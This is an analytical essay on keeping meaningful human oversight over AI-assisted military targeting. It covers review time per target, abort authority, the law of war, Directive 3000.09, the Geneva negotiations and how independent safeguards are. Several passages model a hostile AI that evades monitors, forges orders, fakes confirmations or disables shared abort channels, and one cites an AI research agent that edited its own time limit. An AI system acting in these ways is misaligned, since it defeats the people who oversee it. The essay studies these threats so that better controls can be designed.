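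This is an ideal figure, because it assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time (*WT*) that a vehicle spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't realised that anything is wrong:

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

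If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds, the result falls from 10 to 270/60 + 1 = 5.5.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and each group got a different amount of help with planning. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired whenever the rules of engagement allowed it, and the person had 30 seconds to veto each step. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% in the most automated version and by up to 67% in the others.

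Most of the waiting, 63% in quiet sessions and 72% in busy ones, happened because people didn't realise that a drone needed their attention. One version of the software highlighted future periods of heavy work and recommended ways to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, which suggests that helpful advice can use up an operator's time. The exact percentages deserve little weight because each group had only three people and the simulation ran several times faster than real time.

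Later work supports this. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. It reports a study in which the two most common fan-out models overestimated the fan-out people achieved. The further the operator's estimate was from the robot's ability, the further actual fan-out fell below its upper limit.

Fan-out is also the wrong measure for refusal in one respect. A robot that stops at an obstacle can wait for help, at some cost in performance. A weapon that has picked the wrong target doesn't wait, so the operator has to look at it before the last abort point. Suppose an operator checks *n* weapons in rotation, spending *c* seconds on each, and needs *r* seconds to understand, judge and act, including the link delay. In the worst case, a weapon picks a wrong target just after the operator has looked away, and a full rotation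 passes before anyone sees it. The operator can be sure of catching the error only if

*n* × *c* + *r* ≤ time available.

With 5 seconds for each check, 15 seconds for the rest and 60 seconds available, one person can supervise nine weapons. With only 20 seconds available, they can supervise one. The drones' fan-out of ten doesn't raise these limits, because it measures how well the drones keep working rather than whether anyone could stop them. Hostile software that can detect which weapon the operator is looking at can always act at the worst moment.

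### What the reported tempos imply

In the decision to strike the school at Minab, the reviewers were limited by how much time their workload left for each target, not by the seconds of a missile's flight. The evidence had been available for years.

A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, and ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes. The pace was highest on the first day of the Iran war. By US Central Command's count, relayed in WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, the second day added only about 250 targets. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 11,000 by 28 March, and a White House count reported in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives more than 13,000 over the first 38 days. The Center for Strategic and International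 Studies, a Washington think tank cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day.

| Period of the Iran war | Targets | Time per target, one team | Time per target, ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| First 48 hours | over 1,250 | 2.3 minutes | 23 minutes |
| First 29 days | over 11,000 | 3.8 minutes | 38 minutes |
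| First 38 days | over 13,000 | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Pace after three weeks | 300–500 a day | 2.9–4.8 minutes | 29–48 minutes |

These are averages for teams that never stop working, not measurements of the time anyone spent. Planners can prepare targets before a war begins, as they did for the opening assault on Iran, and several people may review the same target in turn. The number of reviewers is seldom public. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, a single team would get about 60 seconds of useful work out of every 86.

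If it takes a team half an hour to properly check a target against recent imagery, nearby buildings and the age of its record, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or 21 teams working round the clock for a day. A large military could staff that, but the main attraction of the software is that it needs fewer people. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) says that a 20-person team with Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. The comparison covers the whole process, including a lot of copying and forwarding of data that was worth eliminating. Still, if the output is the same, each target gets a hundredth as much human time, and somebody has to decide how much of that time goes to questioning the result.

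An earlier ambition went further. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a 2024 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, on the "ultimate goal" of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Not all tactical decisions are strikes, and a staff of 20 could divide them up and spend 72 seconds on each. But a commander who personally approved every one would have close to the 3-second minimum for understanding anything at all.

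DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Commanders can use the time saved either to review each target for longer or to hit more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review them, though he doesn't give a figure. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), expects the problem to grow as machines take over more tasks, until people can't effectively supervise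 everything AI does and have to trust it.

Ukraine's figures are larger, but they count pieces of equipment detected in video. Avengers, an AI platform built by the defence ministry's innovation centre, analyses footage from drones and fixed cameras. It detects 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, according to the Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. One team reviewing them all around the clock would have about 50 seconds for each. The software takes 2.2 seconds to identify a target, according to The Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian Defence Ministry showcases DELTA system and AI platform Avengers*.

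There are fewer strikes than detections, because a single tank may appear in several videos and Ukraine doesn't have the ammunition to attack everything it sees. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief notes that Avengers doesn't fire weapons and that people still validate the targets and allocate the munitions. It warns that at some volume validation becomes a fiction, with exhausted analysts approving what they can't re-evaluate. Where that point lies depends on how many detections go forward as proposed strikes and how many people check them, and neither number is public.

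The volume has since grown. Janes reports that, in August 2026, the ministry said a detection system trained with the platform processed more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and found 70% of all targets in real time. No staff of a practical size could watch all that video, so software has to do some of the filtering. The 70% figure is the share of real targets that the system finds. An operator deciding whether to refuse needs to know how many of the system's detections are false, which that figure doesn't measure.

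### How long reviewers actually take

The best-known figure for how long a real review took comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers who had used Lavender. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person was a terrorist. It said its systems were tools for analysts, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

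The military's reply didn't give a typical review time, so it doesn't directly contradict the 20-second figure. A directive can require an independent examination without ensuring that anyone has time for one. But the figure rests on anonymous testimony, which Kahn and colleagues doubt.

If the officer's account is accurate, the reviews seem more likely to have been short because his superiors had already decided how much checking a target deserved than because he lacked time. Reviewing fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes less than 17 minutes. Unless he had many other duties, he could have spent ten minutes on each and finished in a little over eight hours. Giving such an officer more time would change little, because the standard for an adequate review would stay the same.

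### When waiting costs lives

The case against requiring time for a human to decide is strongest in air defence. Suppose 40 attack drones approach a city over three minutes, and an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each interception. The operator can approve only 18, so the other 22 drones get through and may kill people on the ground. The Cipher Brief argues on these grounds that approving every intercept in a saturation attack, one with more incoming weapons than the defenders can handle individually, can cause more civilian and military casualties than supervised automatic fire. It cites Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as a system that needs no approval for each shot.

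This objection holds for shot-by-shot approval, but people can still make the decision earlier. A commander can authorise a defensive system in advance to fire at a defined class of incoming objects, over a defined area, for a limited period. The commander then makes the judgement when nobody is under attack and there is time to consider what else might fly through the area. A 2023 US Defense Department directive follows this approach. It permits supervised systems to select and engage targets for time-critical defence, particularly of fixed installations and of platforms facing saturation attacks.

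The limits have to be narrow because fire that is meant to be defensive also kills the wrong people, as it did the Tornado's crew and everyone on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. Authority to fire at anything that looks threatening is much more dangerous than authority to fire at small, slow drones over a power station at night, since very few objects fitting that description have people on board.

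The argument also doesn't apply to most attacks on ground targets, because a school or a barracks will be in the same place in an hour. Mobile missile launchers are a harder case. One left alone for ten minutes may fire and move, so a commander could reasonably accept a shorter review. The danger is that people will call any target they want to hit quickly "time-critical". A would-be AI controller would have a strong incentive to apply that label widely, or to display an attack that isn't happening. The authority to declare an emergency, and at least one way of confirming it, must therefore lie outside the system that gains freedom to fire.

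### Whether a forced pause helps

Outside such emergencies, a simple remedy would be to make the system wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

Five seconds seems too short to do much good. The group's own paper argues that an operator with ten seconds or less can't process a recommendation and override it, as in the Patriot shootdowns. It defends five seconds as a conservative minimum, necessary for oversight but not sufficient. The proposal's exemptions may do more than its pause, because somebody would have to justify removing the human each time. But a legal minimum can also become the normal amount, and an officer who spent five seconds approving a strike on a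 house full of people could then say that the law required no more.

Longer pauses have some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredients to replace in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, while others had to decide before seeing it or had to ask for it. Taken together, these obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong advice than when the advice and an explanation appeared at once. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, and the experiment didn't reproduce the fatigue or danger of combat. Still, it suggests that a pause is most useful before the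 machine's recommendation appears, when the operator can still form an independent view.

The default action when the pause runs out also matters. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the drone fired unless the operator vetoed the attack within 30 seconds, so the veto offered no protection if the operator missed the notice. The experiment measured waiting times, not whether people vetoed the right attacks, so it can't show whether the 30 seconds improved their judgement.

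In signal detection theory, extra time improves sensitivity only if the operator uses it to get better evidence or to read the existing evidence more carefully. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. At Minab, five minutes with a recent photograph would have been more useful than an hour with the database entry.

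Pauses of this length would take a lot of staff time if they applied to every target, and tired reviewers would probably use them to start on the next item in the queue. They are practical for some targets, though. Giving 100 of 1,000 targets an extra 15 minutes and a fresh image would take 25 hours of work, or roughly one more team for a day. Targets based on old records and buildings near homes or schools are obvious candidates. The targeting software shouldn't select them, since a hostile system would mark its own wrongful strikes as routine, and a random sample of the routine targets should get the same check.

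## Authority and a working means to abort

An operator who learns in time that a strike is wrong still has to be able to stop it. People who say an operator "can abort" may mean that the law permits or requires an abort, that others in the chain of command will act on the operator's decision, or that the operator has a working control.

### Permission, standing and control

A person can have any of these without the rest.

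| Situation | What the person has | What the person lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst notices that a listed barracks now has a playground, and writes a note | Permission, and arguably a duty, to object | Standing to halt anything, and any control over a weapon |
| A commander orders the recall of a missile that has no receiver | Permission and standing | A working control |
| A squadron leader's crews would obey her recall, but headquarters has reserved that decision for itself | Standing with her crews, and a working radio | Permission |
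| A technician could cut the power to a launcher, against orders | A working control | Permission and standing |

The analyst who reportedly noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 was in much the same position as the one in the table. In the counterfactual test, a person without standing or a working control is less likely to stop the strike by acting, while a person without permission is mostly less likely to act.

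An operator whose approval is required can refuse by withholding it, which takes no equipment. If the strike will go ahead unless someone intervenes, the operator needs permission, standing and a working control, all before the last abort point.

### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The preceding paragraph applies to people who plan or decide on attacks, but this one doesn't specify who must act, so lawyers commonly read it as covering a pilot or missile crew too. The United States has signed the protocol without ratifying it, but the International Committee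 of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers a similar duty binding on every state under customary law.

The duty begins only once the problem "becomes apparent", and a crew that has only coordinates may never discover it. Under a separate rule in the protocol, attackers who are unsure whether a school is serving a military purpose must presume that it isn't. That rule would have protected the school at Minab if the reviewers had known it was a school and wondered how Iran was using it, but their record showed a Revolutionary Guard facility.

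The duty to suspend an attack also doesn't give anyone the means to do it. If a weapon can't receive commands after launch, its crew can't suspend the attack, even when the mistake becomes apparent.

### Why "manifestly unlawful" is a poor test for bad data

A separate body of law deals with people who carry out unlawful orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, obeying an order excuses a person from responsibility for a crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

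Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

The words "manifestly" and "patently" suit an order to shoot prisoners, because anyone who hears it can tell it is criminal. An order to hit a Revolutionary Guard compound at a given location sounds lawful. The order at Minab was wrongful because the location was a school, and a crew could not have learned that from the order. Under these rules, such a crew would probably have a good defence for firing and almost no legal basis for refusing.

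An operator is more often doubtful than certain. In the worked example of a capable operator reviewing 1,000 targets, only about 2% of refusals were right, so if the operator had disobeyed an order each time, nearly all of those orders would have been lawful. A duty to disobey is therefore a poor safeguard against bad data. A right to have the strike held while somebody checks would serve a doubtful operator better. It is a much smaller demand on an army than a right to disobey, and closer to the duty to suspend an attack.

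A would-be AI controller would benefit from the presumption of lawfulness. An order forged by software isn't legally an order, because no superior gave it, and nobody has to obey it. But an operator who can't tell it is forged will presume it is lawful, so the forger only has to make the order look ordinary.

### Whether troops know the duty

In June 2025, Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US service members. About four in five understood that they had a duty to disobey unlawful orders, while 9% said they would obey any order. The examples respondents gave of orders they would refuse tended to be flagrant, such as orders to harm civilians or torture prisoners.

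The survey is good evidence that most troops know the rule. It is weaker evidence of what they would do, since telling a researcher that you would disobey has no consequences. It also can't show how they would treat an order that looks lawful but isn't.

The duty became a political dispute in November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon opened an inquiry into one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and reminded troops that the law presumes orders to be lawful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly in January 2026 and moved to reduce his retirement rank, but a federal judge blocked the reduction the following month.

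The lawmakers said they were only restating existing law. Their critics replied that warning troops without naming a specific order would encourage them to doubt lawful ones. Both descriptions of the law are accurate, since troops must refuse unlawful orders, but orders are presumed lawful. An operator who hears mostly about the presumption may reasonably conclude that questioning a target is risky.

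### Abort calls in close air support

In close air support, aircraft attack targets near friendly ground troops, and stopping an attack is a routine part of the job. A trained controller, usually on the ground, directs the pilot to the target and gives clearance to attack. Under US doctrine, the controller keeps the authority to abort throughout, even when a single clearance covers several attacks, and uses it by repeating the word "abort" over the radio. Clearance permits the aircrew to release a weapon, but they can hold it if they lose sight of the target or something looks wrong.

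The abort call includes no reason, because nobody has time to debate one during an attack run. The controller and crew may agree on a code beforehand, so that an enemy who gets onto the radio can't call off the attack.

Stopping an attack is therefore easier than starting one, which needs several people's agreement. Suppose three people can each call an abort, and each independently has a 50% chance of spotting a wrongful attack. The chance that at least one of them stops it is

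1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88.

If each of them also aborts 5% of rightful attacks by mistake, together they stop 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of rightful attacks. This is usually acceptable if the aircraft can return a few minutes later, but it may not be if soldiers are about to be overrun.

An abort call has little downside because the attack can usually resume. But that also means it prevents a wrongful strike only if someone uses the pause to find out what is wrong. An abort call no longer works once the aircraft has released a weapon that nobody can divert.

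### What happens after a refusal

A person who refuses an order outright risks far more than one who calls off an attack run. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command is a crime under US military law, and the maximum penalty in wartime is death. Even asking about orders can end a career. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him, although he hadn't refused an order. An operator who suspects that an AI system is issuing orders would have to ask a similar question about their source.

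A strike may go ahead even after an operator refuses to carry it out. Another aircraft in the same formation may be able to attack within minutes. Software that assigns tasks could send the order to a different console within seconds, without telling the next operator about the refusal. The first operator would then have had no real option to stop the strike, even if every control worked.

Suppose each crew would refuse a particular wrongful strike with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If only one crew can carry it out, the refusal stops it 90% of the time. If the order can pass through five crews in turn, all five have to refuse, and the probability of that is

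0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The strike now goes ahead 41% of the time, although none of the crews has become any less careful.

One remedy is to attach a refusal to the target instead of the person who refused. A single objection would then stop every crew from striking the target until someone who had not requested the strike rechecked it. A commander would still need the power to overrule objections, because most are mistaken, but would have to do so under their own name. The next crew would see both the objection and the commander's decision. For this to work against a hostile targeting system, the list of blocked targets has to be stored where that system can't edit it.

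Such a system could also affect who gets the chance to refuse. If software rates crews by how reliably they complete their tasks, someone who often objects may receive fewer tasks without anyone deciding to punish them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous functions in weapons. Its best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," but it does not define "appropriate."

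The directive requires a system to complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, the system must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to turn a system's functions on and off.

These rules help when a weapon strays from its instructions but do little when the instructions themselves are wrong, because a missile that hits the school at its programmed coordinates has stayed within its limits. A weapon can also satisfy the rule on limits by ending an engagement itself, even if no human can abort the strike.

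Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani interpret the policy more generously in *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026). They write that, in practice, commanders and operators must retain the ability to understand, intervene in and override a system's functions when necessary. That would give operators much of what they need to genuinely refuse a strike. But requiring appropriate judgement doesn't guarantee an override after launch, since a military could decide that careful judgement beforehand was enough. Mako and Al-Thani themselves think the standard risks becoming more formal than substantive without safeguards such as minimum review protocols and stricter control for high-risk functions.

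### The 2026 targeting doctrine and the order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what US forces fire at, may change how much depends on the operator's ability to abort a strike. Bloomberg reviewed the April 2026 revision, which the Pentagon has not released. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as having a human "in the loop" who initiates actions. The chapter envisages moving to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

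If this happens, the operator's task will change from starting strikes to stopping them, and a strike can go ahead even if the operator does nothing. A working abort channel will then matter much more, even if the operator and equipment stay the same.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine. The doctrine also makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tools they use. It acknowledges that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply any.

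Those guidelines could come from a new version of Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished. It would matter a lot to the operator whether a new version kept the requirement to end an engagement that goes outside its set limits, and whether it guaranteed that a human could intervene after launch.

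### The Geneva text

The main international discussions take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on elements of a possible agreement.

Under the group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements that a system can undertake autonomously. They should ensure that the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. They should also ensure that people can switch it off in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

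The "and/or" weakens this last measure a good deal. A weapon that shuts itself down after 20 minutes would meet it even if nobody could stop the weapon before then. A self-destruct mechanism limits how long a mistake can last, but it doesn't let someone who has just seen children near the target call off the strike. The draft also used "should" for these measures, which made them recommendations.

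A later draft went further in some respects. According to an August working paper by the ICRC (2026), one paragraph required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate.

The experts adopted their final report early on 5 September. Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, reports that the final version drops all four of those requirements, as well as references to design, development and ethical considerations. It also narrows the scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it includes restrictions on systems that can't comply.

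Losing the references to design and development probably matters most for refusal. A commander can decide on the day of an attack to supervise a weapon more closely, but can't add a receiver to a missile that was built without one. Traceability might also have helped, because a record of where a target came from would give an operator something to check. Losing explainability seems less important, since accurate facts about the target can often take its place.

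It isn't clear whether the measure on timely deactivation was kept. Human Rights Watch doesn't list it among the deletions, but Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In the December draft, the deactivation measure was part of a list of such guidance. France's delegate said limits on a system changing its own mission parameters were among the elements that were absent and needed more work.

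Even the fullest draft would not have covered many machine-mediated strikes. It defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. While the final text was being drafted, the group's chair explained that the criterion is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic UN transcript. He distinguished between a specific group of targets picked by personnel and a category within which the system makes its own choices. A weapon that chooses within a category meets the definition. The Minab strike probably falls outside it if people approved the target and the missiles flew to the coordinates they were given, however much software shaped the approval.

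States also interpret the remaining text differently. At the same session, Turkey stated for the record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Italy's delegate later described human judgement and control as exercised "directly or indirectly". Under either interpretation, a state could accept the report and still deploy weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

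### The American and Russian reasons

The United States has long argued that no single standard of control can fit every weapon. Mako and Al-Thani set out its reasoning. A system defending against a heavy drone attack may need less human input at the time than a munition that loiters over a city looking for targets. Fixed standards could put US forces at a disadvantage against enemies who don't observe them. The law already requires human judgement to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh civilian harm and take precautions, and humans remain accountable for the result. In March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

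According to Breaking Defense (2023), US officials had earlier objected to treaties in general because they feared that a formal treaty would hold back legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in countries that complied, and would ignore the dangers of faulty algorithms outside autonomous weapons. The second point has some force, because much of the Minab failure seems to have happened before anyone launched a weapon.

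Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He said such weapons could significantly reduce the harm humanitarian law addresses. He called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

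The argument against a single standard is good when the standard is a fixed number of seconds or a rule that someone must always have a hand on the controls, but it is much less persuasive against a standard based on results, such as a requirement that an operator with good reason to refuse be able to stop the strike. That requirement can allow different methods for a drone-defence system and a cruise missile. For the defence system, it might mean that a commander decides in advance where and when the system may fire.

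Accountability is no substitute for the authority and means to abort a strike, because it mostly works after the event. The prospect of punishment may make a commander more careful, but punishment can't stop a missile that has already hit its target. There is also no obvious way for accountability to restrain an AI system that issues orders for its own ends.

Supporters of a treaty have their own reasons for urgency, and Austria's delegate warned the September meeting that many different national approaches could undermine the application of international law. He said that a few delegations had made last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental, and that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations. The US delegate, by contrast, praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. The US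 had rejected "human control" in March but accepted "control" in September, which may reflect a real concession or wording loose enough to concede little. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington had sought flexibility on this subject.

### The mandate of 21 November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. But any party can block consensus. The parties met to decide what to do with the experts' text, and early on 21 November they agreed to a two-year process for developing an instrument. A group of experts will also advise on its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports.

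Magnus Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that at around 2 a.m. the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference was gone. He blames both countries in his headline, but describes only Russian objections in his account of these final hours. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds Israel to the states that opposed binding commitments.

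Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Løvold calls the process non-committal and notes that either Russia or the United States can again veto binding rules at the end.

He expects states that want such rules to pursue them outside the convention. Without Russia or the United States, they could probably agree on a stronger text, perhaps including a duty to build in a working means to abort. But it wouldn't bind either country unless that country joined. In September, South Korea and South Africa warned against splitting the work among several forums, though South Africa wants negotiations.

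## Independence from the system being overseen

An abort control that runs through the software that proposed the strike works only if that software passes the command on. A treaty could require an abort control in every weapon and still allow this design. The operator depends on the system in the same way if their information, orders or training come from it.

### Why a system can't vouch for itself

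Suppose an operator doubts a building's "barracks" label and presses a button marked "verify". If the button queries the database that supplied the label, the answer will be "barracks" whether soldiers or schoolchildren use the building. The operator becomes more confident without learning anything, because a confirmation is evidence only if it would have been less likely had the label been wrong.

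An organisation chart can hide this kind of dependence. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that a manager can draw a factory line and its quality control as two separate things or as one system that includes a person. They argue that managers should evaluate a system together with any outside control that governs its output. A targeting cell may appear as a separate unit on the chart but see only what the targeting software sends it.

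Their example of a monitoring instrument is a car's speedometer, which measures speed more accurately than a driver can judge it. But if the speedometer displayed the cruise control's target speed, the car would always appear to be going at the right speed, even when it wasn't.

### Four dependences

An operator can depend on the system for their picture of the target. To get an independent picture, they need a second sensor with its own route to their screen. Preferably it works differently from the first, since fog that blocks a camera's view may not affect a radar. Two cameras count as one source if the same software processes both videos before the operator sees them. A person rather than the targeting system also has to choose what the operator sees, because a genuine photograph from the wrong year can be as misleading as a fake. A second live view of every target would be expensive,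 but a recent commercial satellite image may be enough for a fixed building.

Operators also need to know who is giving the order. A message on the command network is evidence only that its sender had access to the network. To check the order independently, the operator can call someone they know, on a number they had before the message arrived. Software can now imitate voices, so the two should agree on a code in person and keep it off any networked computer. Even then, the call confirms only that the commander gave the order. If the commander approved the strike because the same targeting system recommended it, the operator has learned nothing new about the target.

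An independent abort channel would have its own radio and power supply, and a receiver on the weapon that acts without going through the guidance computer. The operator also needs a separate way to see the result, such as a radar track of the missile turning away, because a hostile system can fake a confirmation. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what an AI agent has done and when to pause it. They also describe a failure in a system for automating research that Sakana AI tested in 2024. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It could try this because the limit was in code it could change.

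Operators' dependence on the system is least visible in how armed forces select, train and rate them. If the targeting software also generates the training exercises, operators can come to believe it is always right, and if it scores them on speed, they will learn to approve strikes quickly. Independence means that people outside the system write and mark the exercises and decide who gets the job.

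Those people could also add fake wrongful targets to the operator's normal queue, with a block that prevents anyone from firing at them. Airport security staff get similar practice when software inserts images of weapons into their X-ray scans. Take the earlier example of an operator who catches 90% of wrongful strikes and wrongly doubts 5% of the rest. With one wrongful strike in 1,000, only about 2% of refusals are right. Adding 20 fakes raises this to

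0.9 × 21 / (0.9 × 21 + 0.05 × 999) ≈ 27%.

The operator would find out promptly about each fake target they missed, which would give them more reason to keep doubting. However, the targeting system must not be able to tell which targets are fake. If it can, the operator's score on the fakes does not measure how well they review the real strikes it recommends.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, to estimate how much shared causes weaken a pair of safeguards. It is perhaps the most common approach across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The model divides each safeguard's failures into those that affect it alone and those from a common cause. Beta (*β*) is the share from a common cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every safeguard at once.

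Let *q* be the probability that each of two safeguards fails on a given occasion. Both fail if the common cause occurs, which has probability *βq*, or if each happens to fail by itself. To a close approximation,

P(both fail) = *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

If each safeguard fails 1% of the time and they share no causes, both fail on 0.01², or 1 in 10,000, occasions. With a *β* of 0.1, the result is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081,

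or about 1 in 900. Joint failure becomes roughly eleven times as likely, even though 90% of each safeguard's failures are still its own.

| Share of failures in common (*β*) | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 330 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Adding a third safeguard that shares the same cause of failure hardly helps. At a *β* of 0.1, the chance that all three fail is about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,700 for two safeguards with half that *β*. Adding a reviewer who reads the same database may therefore help less than giving one of the existing reviewers a different source of information.

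For industrial sensors, a checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, so the example uses the top of that range. Humphreys's older checklist, from 1987, goes up to 0.3 and penalises poor procedures more heavily than poor physical separation. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in IEC 61508 seem somewhat arbitrary. Neither checklist covers people reviewing targets. At Minab, *β* seems to have been close to 1 for this kind of error, because the reviewers relied on the same record.

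Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which exposes several safeguards to that cause. At Minab, the root cause was an outdated entry, and the coupling factor was the reviewers' reliance on one database. Correcting the entry would have removed only that error, whereas a reviewer with a separate source might also have caught others that nobody had found yet.

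### Why an adversary breaks the model

The beta-factor model describes accidents. Engineers estimate *β* from past failures or from expert judgement about likely ones, but an adversary looks for the component that both safeguards depend on and attacks it.

Suppose the operator's display and the abort link run through one server, and a hostile AI system that tries to take control of it has a 20% chance of succeeding. An attempt then has at least a 20% chance of disabling both safeguards, however rarely the server breaks down by accident. The figure of 1 in 900 could still be correct for accidents, but it doesn't measure this risk.

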